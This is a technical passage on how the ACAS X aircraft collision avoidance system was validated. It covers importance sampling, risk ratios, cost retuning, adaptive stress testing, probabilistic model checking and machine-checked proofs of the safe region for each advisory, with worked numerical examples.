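The simplest way to estimate the probability of an NMAC is to generate N encounters, simulate them all and divide the number of NMACs by N. This is called *Monte Carlo* simulation. It wastes most of the computation, because in the great majority of encounters the aircraft pass far apart. Engineers therefore use *importance sampling*, in which they generate dangerous encounters more often than the model would and then correct for it with weights:

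estimated NMAC probability = (1/N) × Σ w(x) × I(x)

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here I(x) is 1 if encounter x ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of x in the encounter model, and q(x) is the probability with which the engineers generated x.

Suppose that 1 percent of encounters in the model are close, and that a fifth of these, but no others, end in an NMAC. The true probability of an NMAC is then 0.002. Among 10,000 ordinary samples, about 20 would end in an NMAC, and the estimate would have a typical error of 22 percent. If the engineers instead make half of the samples close encounters, each of these gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. About 1,000 samples then end in an NMAC, so the estimate is still about 1,000 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002, but its typical error falls to 3 percent.

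The method can go wrong if the engineers misjudge which encounters are dangerous. In this example, each of the other samples has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If the collision avoidance system turned one of these harmless encounters into an NMAC, the estimate would rise by 10 percent. Katz and colleagues note that a good sampling distribution can be hard to choose, and they describe the cross-entropy method, which improves it over several rounds.

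The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Engineers calculate it by simulating the same encounters with and without the system. A risk ratio of 0.05 means the system prevents 95 percent of NMACs, after subtracting any it causes. The reductions by factors of 8 and 62 reported for TCAS correspond to risk ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016.

Engineers multiply the NMAC probability by the frequency of encounters to get a rate per flight hour. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated about one encounter per 48 flight hours, most of them harmless. If one encounter in 5,000 ended in an NMAC, there would be one NMAC in every 240,000 flight hours.

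### The 2012 assessment

In their 2012 article, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS using encounters from four sources:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert
- random encounters from the encounter model
- models of specific procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, sometimes with added mistakes by pilots or controllers
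- stress tests, which contain unlikely encounters that are difficult to resolve

The stress tests came from the development of TCAS. Chludzinski (1999) describes a set of about two million of these tests, with vertical speeds, accelerations and planned separations somewhat beyond typical values. The aircraft maneuvered at the worst moment for TCAS, which may not be the worst moment for ACAS X.

The risk ratio was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, which means about 46 percent less risk with ACAS X. The article also contains the statement that ACAS X "improves safety by 54%", but 54 percent is the share of the risk that remains (0.0480 ÷ 0.0896). ACAS X issued 40 percent fewer alerts overall, with large differences between types of encounter:

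| Type of encounter | Alerts by TCAS | Alerts by ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight 500 ft apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Level flight or leveling off 1,000 ft apart | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

Alerts increased on parallel runways because the optimization model did not represent parallel approaches. An aircraft on the neighboring approach flies close by but rarely comes closer, whereas in the optimization model any nearby aircraft may stray from its course. Separate tests of parallel approaches were needed to reveal this problem, because the builders of the general encounter model had removed such approaches from its data. The developers solved it by creating a separate table for these approaches, which became the companion mode Xo.

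### Retuning the costs

The alert counts improved further because the developers kept changing the costs. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of work on nine versions of the logic. For each version, the team chose the costs, computed a new table and simulated it on all the test encounters. Experts then reviewed the statistics and hundreds of individual encounters, ranked the problems and decided which costs to change. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

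The first version was safer than TCAS but would have been hard to fly with. It reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS and issued 54 percent more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite. The first three versions also issued climb and descend advisories more often than TCAS did. To reduce these, the team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current and advised vertical rates. Later versions replaced many of the climb and descend advisories with milder ones such as "level off".

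The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48 percent, 59 percent lower than the 3.60 percent for TCAS. *Unresolved* NMACs, which would also have happened without the system, made up 0.67 percentage points of the ACAS X figure. The other 0.81 points, more than half of the remaining risk, were *induced* NMACs, which happened only because of the system's advisories. Induced NMACs were half as frequent as with TCAS.

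ACAS X also issued about two-thirds fewer reversals and 53 percent fewer crossing advisories than TCAS. It strengthened its advisories 6 percent more often, because it tends to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it if necessary. TCAS more often starts with a climb or descent and weakens it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to "level off" more than 9,200 times, and ACAS X did so 14 times.

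The advisories are optimal only in the sense that they minimize expected cost. The team set the costs by adjusting them until experts accepted the simulated behavior, not by measuring how bad an alert or a reversal is. The infinite cost for a second reversal, for example, is a way to forbid one. This is a sensible way to design a system, but the optimization only finds good candidates, and the claim to safety rests on the simulations and the experts' judgment.

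The final results are not an independent test, because Holland and colleagues evaluated the ninth version on the same recorded encounters and American encounter model that had guided the tuning. The team had only a limited number of cost parameters to adjust and could generate fresh encounters from the model, so it is unlikely to have fitted the logic to individual cases. But if the encounter model contains an error, the tuning may have made the logic fit that error. The team did use a European encounter model as an additional safety check.

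The alert counts have a separate bias because the recorded encounters came from a program that monitors TCAS alerts, so they exclude encounters in which TCAS did not alert. The recordings can show how many TCAS alerts ACAS X avoids, but hardly any of the new alerts ACAS X would issue in other encounters.

Risk ratios are also hard to compare between studies. The TCAS risk ratio was 8.96 percent in the 2012 article and 3.60 percent in the 2013 one, although the team was retuning ACAS X, not TCAS. The simulated conditions had probably changed, so each ACAS X figure is useful mainly in comparison with the TCAS figure from the same study.

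### Later evaluations and flight tests

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results that the FAA presented in 2018 for a later version of ACAS Xa, 0.10.3. The largest set contained 75 million encounters.

| Set of encounters | Number | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS 7.1 | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory encounter model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
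| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In 293,101 recorded encounters, ACAS Xa issued 52 percent fewer alerts than TCAS (121,267 compared with 252,656) and fewer reversals (556 compared with 1,029). ACAS Xa was again better on every measure listed, but its safety advantage on the two large sets was much smaller than the 59 percent found in 2013. The reason isn't clear from the figures alone. The developers may have given up some safety for fewer alerts, or the simulated pilots and equipment may have been different.

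The FAA planned twelve types of encounter for the first flight test, in August 2013. According to Katz and colleagues, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests during the development of ACAS Xa. The crews had to keep their aircraft safely separated at all times, so these flights could not measure how often the system prevents an NMAC. The team compared the simulation tools with the real flights and corrected the tools. It also found several performance problems and learned what pilots thought of the alerts.

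In a later operational evaluation, line pilots flew airline-style flights with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, in ordinary traffic rather than scripted encounters. The evaluation showed that the traffic advisory logic needed changes and the tracking software needed adjustments. The team had either not found these problems in the simulations or not yet fixed them.

### Searching for the most likely failure

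Random simulation estimates how often a system fails but is slow to find individual failures. Lee and colleagues, of the ACAS X validation team, developed *adaptive stress testing* to search for failures directly. A search algorithm controls the random part of the simulation, here the turns, climbs and speed changes that pilots make on their own. It looks for the most probable sequence of these that leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

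The algorithm works by collecting a reward:

- Each second, it receives the logarithm of the probability density of the maneuvers it chose, so ordinary flying scores higher than strange flying.
- At the end, it receives a fixed bonus for an NMAC. If there was none, it loses points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely path to an NMAC has the highest total. The penalty for distance guides the algorithm toward near misses before it has found a failure.

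The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read or reset, so they had the search algorithm choose *seeds*, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying it from the start. The algorithm uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of choices, follows promising branches more often than others and completes each trial run at random.

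In the main tests, both aircraft had ACAS Xa run 13, the sensors were free of noise, and pilots followed each new advisory after exactly 5 seconds and each changed advisory after exactly 3. The search started from 100 situations likely to lead to an NMAC and found an NMAC in 18 of them. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none.

In several of these failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot had responded. The pilot then started to climb toward the other aircraft from below, and the reversal came too late. In others, a pilot maneuvered against the advisory during the response delay, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated toward the other as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged such flying extremely rare. They also noted that their simulation left out traffic advisories, which would have warned the crews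 earlier.

With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Some resulted from the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive contradictory messages from two others. Normally that aircraft then stays level while the others go around it. In these cases, all three received contradictory messages, and the system instructed them all to keep the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

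The algorithm was designed to steer the aircraft toward a collision, so the 18 and 25 percent are not failure rates. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 and 75 situations, so those cannot be counted as safe.

*Differential* adaptive stress testing compares two systems, here ACAS X and TCAS, by running a simulation of each side by side with the same seeds. The algorithm receives a reward when the ACAS X simulation ends in an NMAC and the TCAS simulation does not. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 initial situations with ACAS Xa run 15 and kept the ten best paths from each. They then swapped the two systems and repeated the search.

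| System that fails while the other succeeds | Paths with an NMAC, out of 27,000 | Initial situations they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

The counts are consistent with the other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but they are weak evidence by themselves. Paths from the same starting point resemble each other, and the counts depend on how easily the algorithm finds each kind of failure.

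In one encounter, both aircraft were moving vertically toward each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they could not do so before crossing in altitude. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, the aircraft passed safely. In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. Waiting is one way ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts, but these cases show that it can increase the risk of collision when vertical speeds are high.

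TCAS failed in a vertical chase like the one over Überlingen. Both aircraft were descending and had just crossed in altitude when TCAS issued advisories to cross again. It then reversed the advisories, and the aircraft crossed a third time and had a near mid-air collision (NMAC). ACAS X resolved the same encounter with an early "do not descend" advisory, followed by a climb.

### Sampling error and model error

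How much can a test without failures prove? If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The bound shrinks slowly:

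| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 279 (as many as the scripted flight encounters) | about 1 in 93 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 75 million | 1 in 25 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Collisions are too rare for real flights to establish a new system's collision rate in a practical time. The present rate is one collision per 650 million flight hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new system does no worse, the world's jets would have to fly nearly 2 billion hours with it without a collision, which would take about 26 years at the present 75 million hours per year.

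Computers can simulate encounters faster than aircraft can fly them. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project page of a Massachusetts computing center, mentions "billions of virtual test flight hours". At one encounter per 48 flight hours, the 75 million encounters in the SAVAL set would represent 3.6 billion hours. The more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) a simulation produces, the more precise its risk estimate is. If all encounters in the Lincoln Laboratory set counted equally, there were about 1,300 NMACs with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS Xa. Chance would typically change each number by less than 40, so the difference of 260 is real within that model.

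More samples reduce only this *sampling error*, bringing the estimate closer to the NMAC probability in the simulated airspace, which may differ from that in real airspace. In the 2018 results, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 17, 20 or 54 percent, depending on which of the three encounter sets was used. We could not tell from more samples of any set which figure best describes real traffic.

The pilot model can matter even more. Holland and colleagues used the standard pilot response, but around Boston 24 percent of pilots who received a climb advisory went the wrong way. Suppose that for those pilots the risk is the same as without any system, and that all others respond as in the simulation. The risk ratio for ACAS X would then be

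0.76 × 0.0148 + 0.24 × 1 ≈ 0.25

instead of 0.0148. For TCAS it would be about 0.27, and the advantage of ACAS X would shrink from 59 percent to 6 percent. This is only a rough illustration. Some of the Boston pilots were probably in little danger, and ACAS X may handle unresponsive pilots better than TCAS because its optimization allowed for them. Holland and colleagues planned further simulations with varied pilot responses, which would test that directly.

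## Probabilistic model checking of the optimized logic

A simulation estimates the probability of an NMAC from a sample of encounters. *Probabilistic model checking* instead calculates the probability over every path the encounter could take, which a computer can do if the model has a finite number of states. The calculation works backward in time, like the computation of the score table.

### From decisions to a Markov chain

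Once the optimizer has computed the table, each state s has a single advisory π(s), the one with the lowest cost. With no choices left, the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. Let Pₖ(s) be the probability that an encounter in state s with k seconds left ends in an NMAC. At the end, P₀(s) is 1 if s is an NMAC and 0 otherwise. For each earlier second:

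Pₖ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × Pₖ₋₁(s′)

The costs no longer appear. They affect the result only through the advisories they led the optimizer to choose.

In the toy encounter, the recursion gives the 12.5 percent risk from waiting when the aircraft are level with two steps left: 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.125. The 0.25 is the risk if they are still level one step later. The result is exact for the model, with no sampling error.

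Researchers can also check more complicated events, which they write in a formal language called *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). Its main operators are F ("at some point"), G ("always") and X ("in the next second"). The probability of an NMAC is P=?[F NMAC]. Formulas can contain other formulas, as in this one:

P=?[F (P=1[X COC] ∧ P>0.1[F NMAC])]

This is the probability of reaching a state in which the system is certain to give no advisory in the next second, even though the chance of an NMAC is above 10 percent. The program first calculates the two inner probabilities for every state, then marks the states that meet both conditions, and finally calculates the probability of reaching a marked state.

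### A model rebuilt at NASA

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), working at NASA's Ames Research Center, applied this method to ACAS X in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Access restrictions kept them from using the current version, so they rebuilt the early head-on model from the 2011 report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos. They used that report's grid, random accelerations and the smaller of its two probabilistic pilot models. One difference is that their pilot responds to a follow-up advisory with probability 1/5 each second instead of 1/4, which makes the average delay 4 seconds instead of 3.

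The model has 4,815,720 states, which is small for the field, but existing tools could not analyze it. They could not express the interpolation between grid points or load a finished score table. PRISM, a widely used model checker, loaded a simplified version without interpolation, but the researchers stopped it after ten minutes in a conversion step.

The researchers wrote their own model-checking program. The probabilities for one second depend only on those for the second after it, so the program keeps one time layer in memory instead of 40. It also recalculates the transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them. With 12 processor cores it ran about nine times as fast as with one. This allowed them to check grids with more than 500 million states.

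### Undesirable behavior

Every encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with no advisory in force. From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was 0.000692, or about 1 in 1,400. Most of these NMACs happened because the pilot responded late or not at all. When the pilot always responded immediately, the highest probability was 0.000000023, or about 1 in 43 million.

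The researchers then examined the most likely paths to an NMAC with an immediate response. In one, the ownship starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs fast enough to pass well above it, so the system gives no advisory. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb too. Seven seconds later the ownship is only slightly above it, and the system advises a descent, which it strengthens a second later. At that moment the intruder's climb starts to slow, and the aircraft end up 100 feet apart.

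von Essen and Giannakopoulou compare such paths to the Überlingen accident, but the comparison fits only the Boeing, whose crew descended as instructed while the other aircraft descended as well.

The researchers wrote the nested formula above after plotting the advisories and noticing a mouth-shaped area just before the closest approach, where the system gives no advisory even though a collision is imminent. They regard this as an artifact of the costs and point out that "clear of conflict" may mislead the pilot. Katz and colleagues explain a similar gap in a simplified example by noting that neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision at that point.

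The two explanations are compatible, because an alert that comes too late to help still carries a penalty. A pilot in level flight who responds immediately needs about 5.5 seconds to move 100 feet at the model's acceleration and climb rate. The event in the formula is certain if both aircraft are in level flight, less than 100 feet apart vertically and within about 12 seconds of losing horizontal separation. But such situations are rare. From the worst starting state, the probability of the event was only 0.3 percent.

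A third property concerns *split advisories*, in which the system ends an advisory and later issues another. The main cause was again pilots who did not follow the advisory, but split advisories also occurred when pilots responded immediately. In one encounter, the ownship was descending at 2,500 feet per minute toward an intruder that had just begun to descend. The system advised a climb for two seconds and ended the advisory when the intruder leveled off. One second later, it advised a descent.

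The costs may encourage this. In the original model, a direct reversal costs 0.01, while giving no advisory for one second and then issuing a new alert costs slightly less, 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. The researchers suggested this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, the higher reversal penalty that the ACAS X developers later introduced would by itself strengthen the incentive to interrupt the advisory.

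### The effect of the grid

The calculated risk depends on how fine a grid the researchers use for checking. They calculated an overall figure by averaging over starting states in which both aircraft climb or descend at up to 1,000 feet per minute and are on course to arrive at nearly the same altitude. These encounters are far more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so the figures can't be compared with those from an encounter model.

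The original policy had 4.85 NMACs per 10,000 encounters with altitudes spaced every 50 feet, and 2.90 with altitudes spaced every 10 feet. The researchers also simulated the same policy without a grid for the aircraft's motion. From 38.8 million simulated encounters, they estimated with 95 percent probability that the rate was between 2.48 and 2.58 per 10,000.

The coarser grid therefore nearly doubled the apparent risk. This is probably partly because a grid adds false spread to steady motion. It may also be because the researchers counted a separation of exactly 100 feet as an NMAC, and many more encounters end at exactly 100 feet on a coarse grid. In their tests, a coarse grid always overestimated the risk, but they note that this is not guaranteed.

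About 9,800 of the 38.8 million simulated encounters ended in an NMAC, enough for a precise estimate. But if the pilot always responds immediately, the same number of simulations from the worst starting state would produce fewer than one NMAC on average, so simulation could miss it entirely. Model checking is exhaustive, so it finds such an NMAC and provides the path that leads to it.

### Choosing the costs systematically

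The researchers also used their program to compute new policies. They first kept the original costs and made the grid finer, expecting a safer policy. Instead, the new policies had fewer alerts and significantly more NMACs than the original policy on the same grid. Their expected cost was lower, so the optimization had worked correctly, but the costs produced a different balance between safety and alerts on the finer grid. Designers who refine the grid therefore have to tune the costs again.

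For this, they proposed replacing trial and error with a search. Experts first set a target, such as a maximum NMAC probability and a maximum number of alerts. The program computes the best policy for each goal alone, then tries new costs between those extremes. Each result narrows the range of performance that could still be possible. The search ends when it finds enough policies that meet the target or proves that none exists in the model. It would take exponentially many steps in the worst case, but little more than 100 policies were enough in these experiments.

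The program used this search to find policies on finer grids that were at least as good as the original on every measure. The next table compares one of them with the original.

| Policy | Altitude steps used for checking | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, computed with 100 ft steps | 50 ft | 4.85 | 0.6310 |
| New, computed with 50 ft steps | 50 ft | 4.19 | 0.6306 |
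| Original | 10 ft | 2.90 | 0.6245 |
| New | 10 ft | 2.31 | 0.6308 |

On the 50-foot grid, the new policy is safer and issues fewer alerts than the original. On the 10-foot grid, it is still safer but issues slightly more alerts. The ranking of policies can therefore depend on the grid, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommend simulation for the final comparison. In simulation, the new policy had between 2.06 and 2.16 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, about 17 percent fewer than the original.

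Finer steps in altitude alone reduced NMACs by about 15 percent, whereas finer steps in vertical rate alone reduced them by only about 0.5 percent. A table with three times as many altitude steps and the original vertical rates did about as well in simulation as one with twice as many steps in all three variables, even though the first was about 3 times the size of the original table and the second more than 7 times. But the simulated risk was higher with five times as many altitude steps than with three times as many.

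### Work at Johns Hopkins

A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which took part in the validation of ACAS X, built its own Markov chain of aircraft flight and the system's advisories. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) describes the team's method, which calculates the probability of an event from every state in the model and the most likely sequence of states leading to it. The team studied NMACs as well as sequences of advisories that would make the system hard to use, and confirmed many of its observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

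Adaptive stress testing also looks for the most likely sequence, and several researchers worked on both methods. Adaptive stress testing runs the actual ACAS X software but may miss the most likely failure. Model checking always finds the most likely failure in the Markov chain, but the chain is a simplification, so a path found there still has to be replayed in a detailed simulation to see whether the real software would behave the same way.

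### How far the guarantee extends

The results are exhaustive for the discretized model. However, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) object in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that the NASA study inherits many of the assumptions behind ACAS X, as well as the errors from discretization, and that researchers would have to repeat it in full for every new version.

The first objection is more serious. If real intruders maneuver more sharply than the optimization model assumes, a check against the same model will miss the danger too. The NASA study could reveal unwanted effects of the costs and the grid, but few errors in the assumptions about pilots and aircraft. This limits the study more than the method, since a table computed from one model can be checked against another. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou mention that their program allows such a check, although they did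 not try it, and they planned to add a more adversarial intruder.

Repeating the analysis on run 13 would be harder because its tables are much larger. The early model had fewer than 5 million states, while the two sub-tables of run 13 allow about 27 trillion combinations. Lee and colleagues write that exhaustive methods scale poorly to large state spaces, so researchers often simplify the model or check only part of the system. The NASA model, for example, omits sensor errors, online costs and coordination with the other aircraft.

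The discretization error also has a possible remedy. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, divide the continuous state space into cells. For each cell, they assume that the controller gives the worst advisory it could give anywhere in that cell. They also assume that each possible movement takes the aircraft to the most dangerous cell it could reach. Every approximation raises the calculated probability, so the result is an upper bound for the continuous states. The bound still depends on the assumed probabilities of the aircraft's accelerations.

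Jeannin and colleagues prefer proofs about continuous motion that don't depend on a particular score table. Such a proof covers every motion its assumptions allow, however improbable. The 2021 paper on neural network controllers explains that if the assumptions allow enough freedom, some sequence of accelerations will probably lead to a collision, and a worst-case analysis will then classify the system as unsafe without indicating how likely that sequence is. In the NASA study, NMACs were possible both with pilots who always responded immediately and with pilots who might not, so a worst-case analysis would reject the system in both cases. But the highest NMAC probability was about 30,000 times greater in the second case, which matters to designers deciding what to fix first.

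## Machine-checked proofs of when an advisory prevents a collision

A worst-case proof about continuous flight needs differential equations for the aircraft's motion. The score table is too large to analyze together with these equations, so Jeannin and colleagues left it out of the proof. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have an NMAC, and they had a computer check the proof. They compared the safe regions with the table's advisories in a separate step, so when the FAA changes the table, the team has to repeat only the comparison.

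In 1997, Lygeros and Lynch worked out an earlier proof by hand, which gave a minimum vertical separation at the closest approach for TCAS. Jeannin and colleagues point out that it assumed one aircraft would end up with a climb advisory and the other with a descend advisory. Their own proof makes no such assumption about which advisory the system gives.

### Hybrid programs

A *hybrid system* combines discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with continuous motion. The researchers described their hybrid system in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for proving statements about *hybrid programs*. These look like ordinary computer programs but can contain differential equations.

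| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := 5 | Set x to 5 |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any number |
| ?P | Continue if P is true; otherwise discard this run |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| (α)∗ | Run α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = f & Q} | Let x change at the rate f for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

The formula p → [α]q means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of the program α. For example:

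h > 100 ∧ v ≥ 0 → [{h′ = v}] h > 100

An aircraft above 100 feet that is not descending will still be above 100 feet after flying at a constant vertical rate. The differential equation can stop at any moment, so a property that holds after every possible run holds throughout the flight.

The simplest ACAS X model describes a head-on encounter with a pilot who responds immediately. It has these variables:

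- r is the horizontal distance to the intruder, which becomes negative after the aircraft pass each other.
- h is the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's.
- c is the closing speed.
- v is the ownship's vertical rate relative to the intruder, and a is its vertical acceleration.
- w is the direction of the advisory, +1 for "at least this rate" and −1 for "at most this rate".
- u is the advised vertical rate, also relative to the intruder.
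- b is the smallest acceleration with which a pilot follows an advisory, normally g/4.

With these letters, and without some conditions on the constants, the formula is:

```
1   Safe(w, u) →
2   [ ( ( ?true
3         ∪ ( (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := ∗; ?Safe(w, u) ) );
4       a := ∗;
5       { r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  w·v ≥ w·u ∨ w·a ≥ b }
6     )∗ ] ( |r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100 )
```

Line by line, it means:

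1. At the start, the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory.
2. ACAS X can keep the current advisory. The test "?true" always succeeds, so the system always has at least this option.
3. Alternatively, it can choose any direction and any vertical rate, provided that the intruder is in the safe region of the new advisory.
4. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration.
5. Both aircraft fly on. The condition after "&" requires the pilot either to have reached the advised rate already or to be accelerating toward it at b or more.
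6. Lines 2 to 5 can repeat any number of times, and the aircraft are always more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically.

Line 3 replaces the score table. The system in the model picks its advisories arbitrarily from those that pass the test, so the theorem holds for any method of choosing advisories that respects the safe regions. Line 5 is more questionable, because if a pilot doesn't comply, the program discards the run and the theorem doesn't cover that flight. The original formula uses symbols instead of fixed numbers for the dimensions of the NMAC cylinder, so it would still apply if the FAA changed them.

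*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) presents the first proofs, which Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues carried out in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for this logic. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. For their longer 2016 article, the team used its successor, KeYmaera X, to prove the regions for an immediate response and all the results on follow-up advisories. The article lists KeYmaera as the prover for the delayed response and for the reduction from three dimensions to two. The KeYmaera X proofs use Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, for much of the arithmetic, so they also depend on its answers being correct.

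### The worst path and the safe region

Suppose the pilot receives an instruction to climb at u or more, and the ownship's vertical rate v is still below that. The pilot may climb faster than instructed, and in this model there is no upper limit. The lowest permitted path is the one on which the pilot does the bare minimum, accelerating at exactly b until the vertical rate is u and then holding that rate. The ownship's height above its starting altitude after t seconds is

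v × t + ½ × b × t², while t is less than (u − v) ÷ b

u × t − (u − v)² ÷ (2b), from then on

This path is a parabola followed by a straight line. If the ownship is already climbing faster than u, the lowest permitted path is a straight line with climb rate u from the start.

The NMAC cylinder, 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet tall, moves with the ownship. Every permitted flight is on or above the lowest path, so the intruder is safe if it stays beside or below the cylinder as the cylinder moves along that path. An intruder above the path is not in the safe region, however high it is, because the ownship's pilot could climb into it. The exception is an intruder that is already more than 500 feet behind the ownship.

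This description, which contains the words "for every time t", is the *implicit* form of the safe region, and it suits the proof well. To prove a statement about a program that repeats, the researchers need an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every repetition. The safe region is an invariant. If the current lowest path clears the intruder, then one second later a pilot who complies will be on or above that path and climbing at least as fast as it does. The new lowest path is therefore never below the rest of the old one, so it clears the intruder too.

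The implicit form is impractical for checking billions of table entries, because there are infinitely many times t. For that purpose, Jeannin and colleagues derived an *explicit* form, a set of inequalities in which t does not appear. An intruder at distance r is within 500 feet horizontally from time (r − 500) ÷ c until time (r + 500) ÷ c. It has to be more than 100 feet below the lowest point of the path in that interval. Where this point is depends on the shape of the path:

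- If the ownship descends throughout the interval, the lowest point is at the end.
- If it stops descending during the interval, the lowest point is the bottom of the parabola.
- If it climbs throughout the interval, the lowest point is at the beginning.

The explicit form has six such cases, since the path may be on the parabola or the straight line and some advisories permit a limited descent. For an ownship that has reached the advised climb rate before the interval begins, the condition is

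h < u × (r − 500) ÷ c − (u − v)² ÷ (2b) − 100

The researchers first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit form but found this much harder. They then proved safety for the implicit form and separately proved the two forms equivalent, so the explicit inequalities are as trustworthy as the implicit definition. An algorithm called quantifier elimination could in principle have derived the explicit form automatically, but it would have taken unreasonably long. Most of the work was simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables by hand.

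*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method that automatically derives an explicit region from the path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same proof as a case study in how to rewrite a verified model without proving its safety again from the beginning.

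### An example, with and without a delay

Suppose the ownship and the intruder are both in level flight, 10,500 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. ACAS X advises a climb of 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), and the pilot immediately accelerates upward at g/4, or 8.04 feet per second squared.

The ownship reaches the advised rate after about 3 seconds. The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after (10,500 − 500) ÷ 500 = 20 seconds. By then the lowest permitted path has risen by

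25 × 20 − 25² ÷ (2 × 8.04) = 500 − 39 = 461 feet

The bottom of the cylinder is 100 feet lower, so the climb is safe if the intruder is less than about 361 feet above the ownship's starting altitude.

Pilots don't respond immediately, so the researchers also made a model with a delay. During the delay, the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction up to some limit, for which the 2016 article gives g/2 as the usual value. The worst path then begins with a second parabola, which curves away from the advisory. With a delay of 5 seconds, it works out as follows:

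- In the first 5 seconds, the ownship drops ½ × 16.1 × 5² = 201 feet and reaches a descent rate of 80.4 feet per second, about 4,800 feet per minute.
- The pilot then starts to comply at g/4. It takes another 10 seconds to stop the descent, by which time the ownship is about 603 feet below its starting altitude.
- At 20 seconds, the ownship has climbed back a little. Its change in height since the end of the delay is 25 × 15 − (25 + 80.4)² ÷ (2 × 8.04) = −316 feet, so it is 201 + 316 = 517 feet below its starting altitude.

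After subtracting another 100 feet for the cylinder, the intruder has to be more than about 617 feet *below* the ownship's starting altitude. A comparison with milder assumptions shows where the difference of 978 feet comes from:

| Pilot's behavior before complying | The climb is safe if the intruder is |
|---|---|
| Responds immediately | less than 361 ft above |
| Flies level for 5 seconds | less than 236 ft above |
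| Accelerates downward at up to g/3 for 5 seconds | more than 243 ft below |
| Accelerates downward at up to g/2 for 5 seconds | more than 617 ft below |

The delay alone can leave the aircraft 125 feet lower at closest approach, and letting the pilot push it down at g/2 can lower it by another 853 feet. By symmetry, a descent at 1,500 feet per minute is safe only if the intruder is more than 617 feet above. If the intruder is anywhere between 617 feet below and 617 feet above, neither advisory is in its safe region, although 21 seconds remain until the closest approach. The proof is correct, but pilots very rarely reach a descent rate of 4,800 feet per minute from level cruise before obeying a climb advisory, and the size of the safe region depends heavily on whether the model allows for this. In a 2015 overview, Jeannin and colleagues used a limit of g/3.

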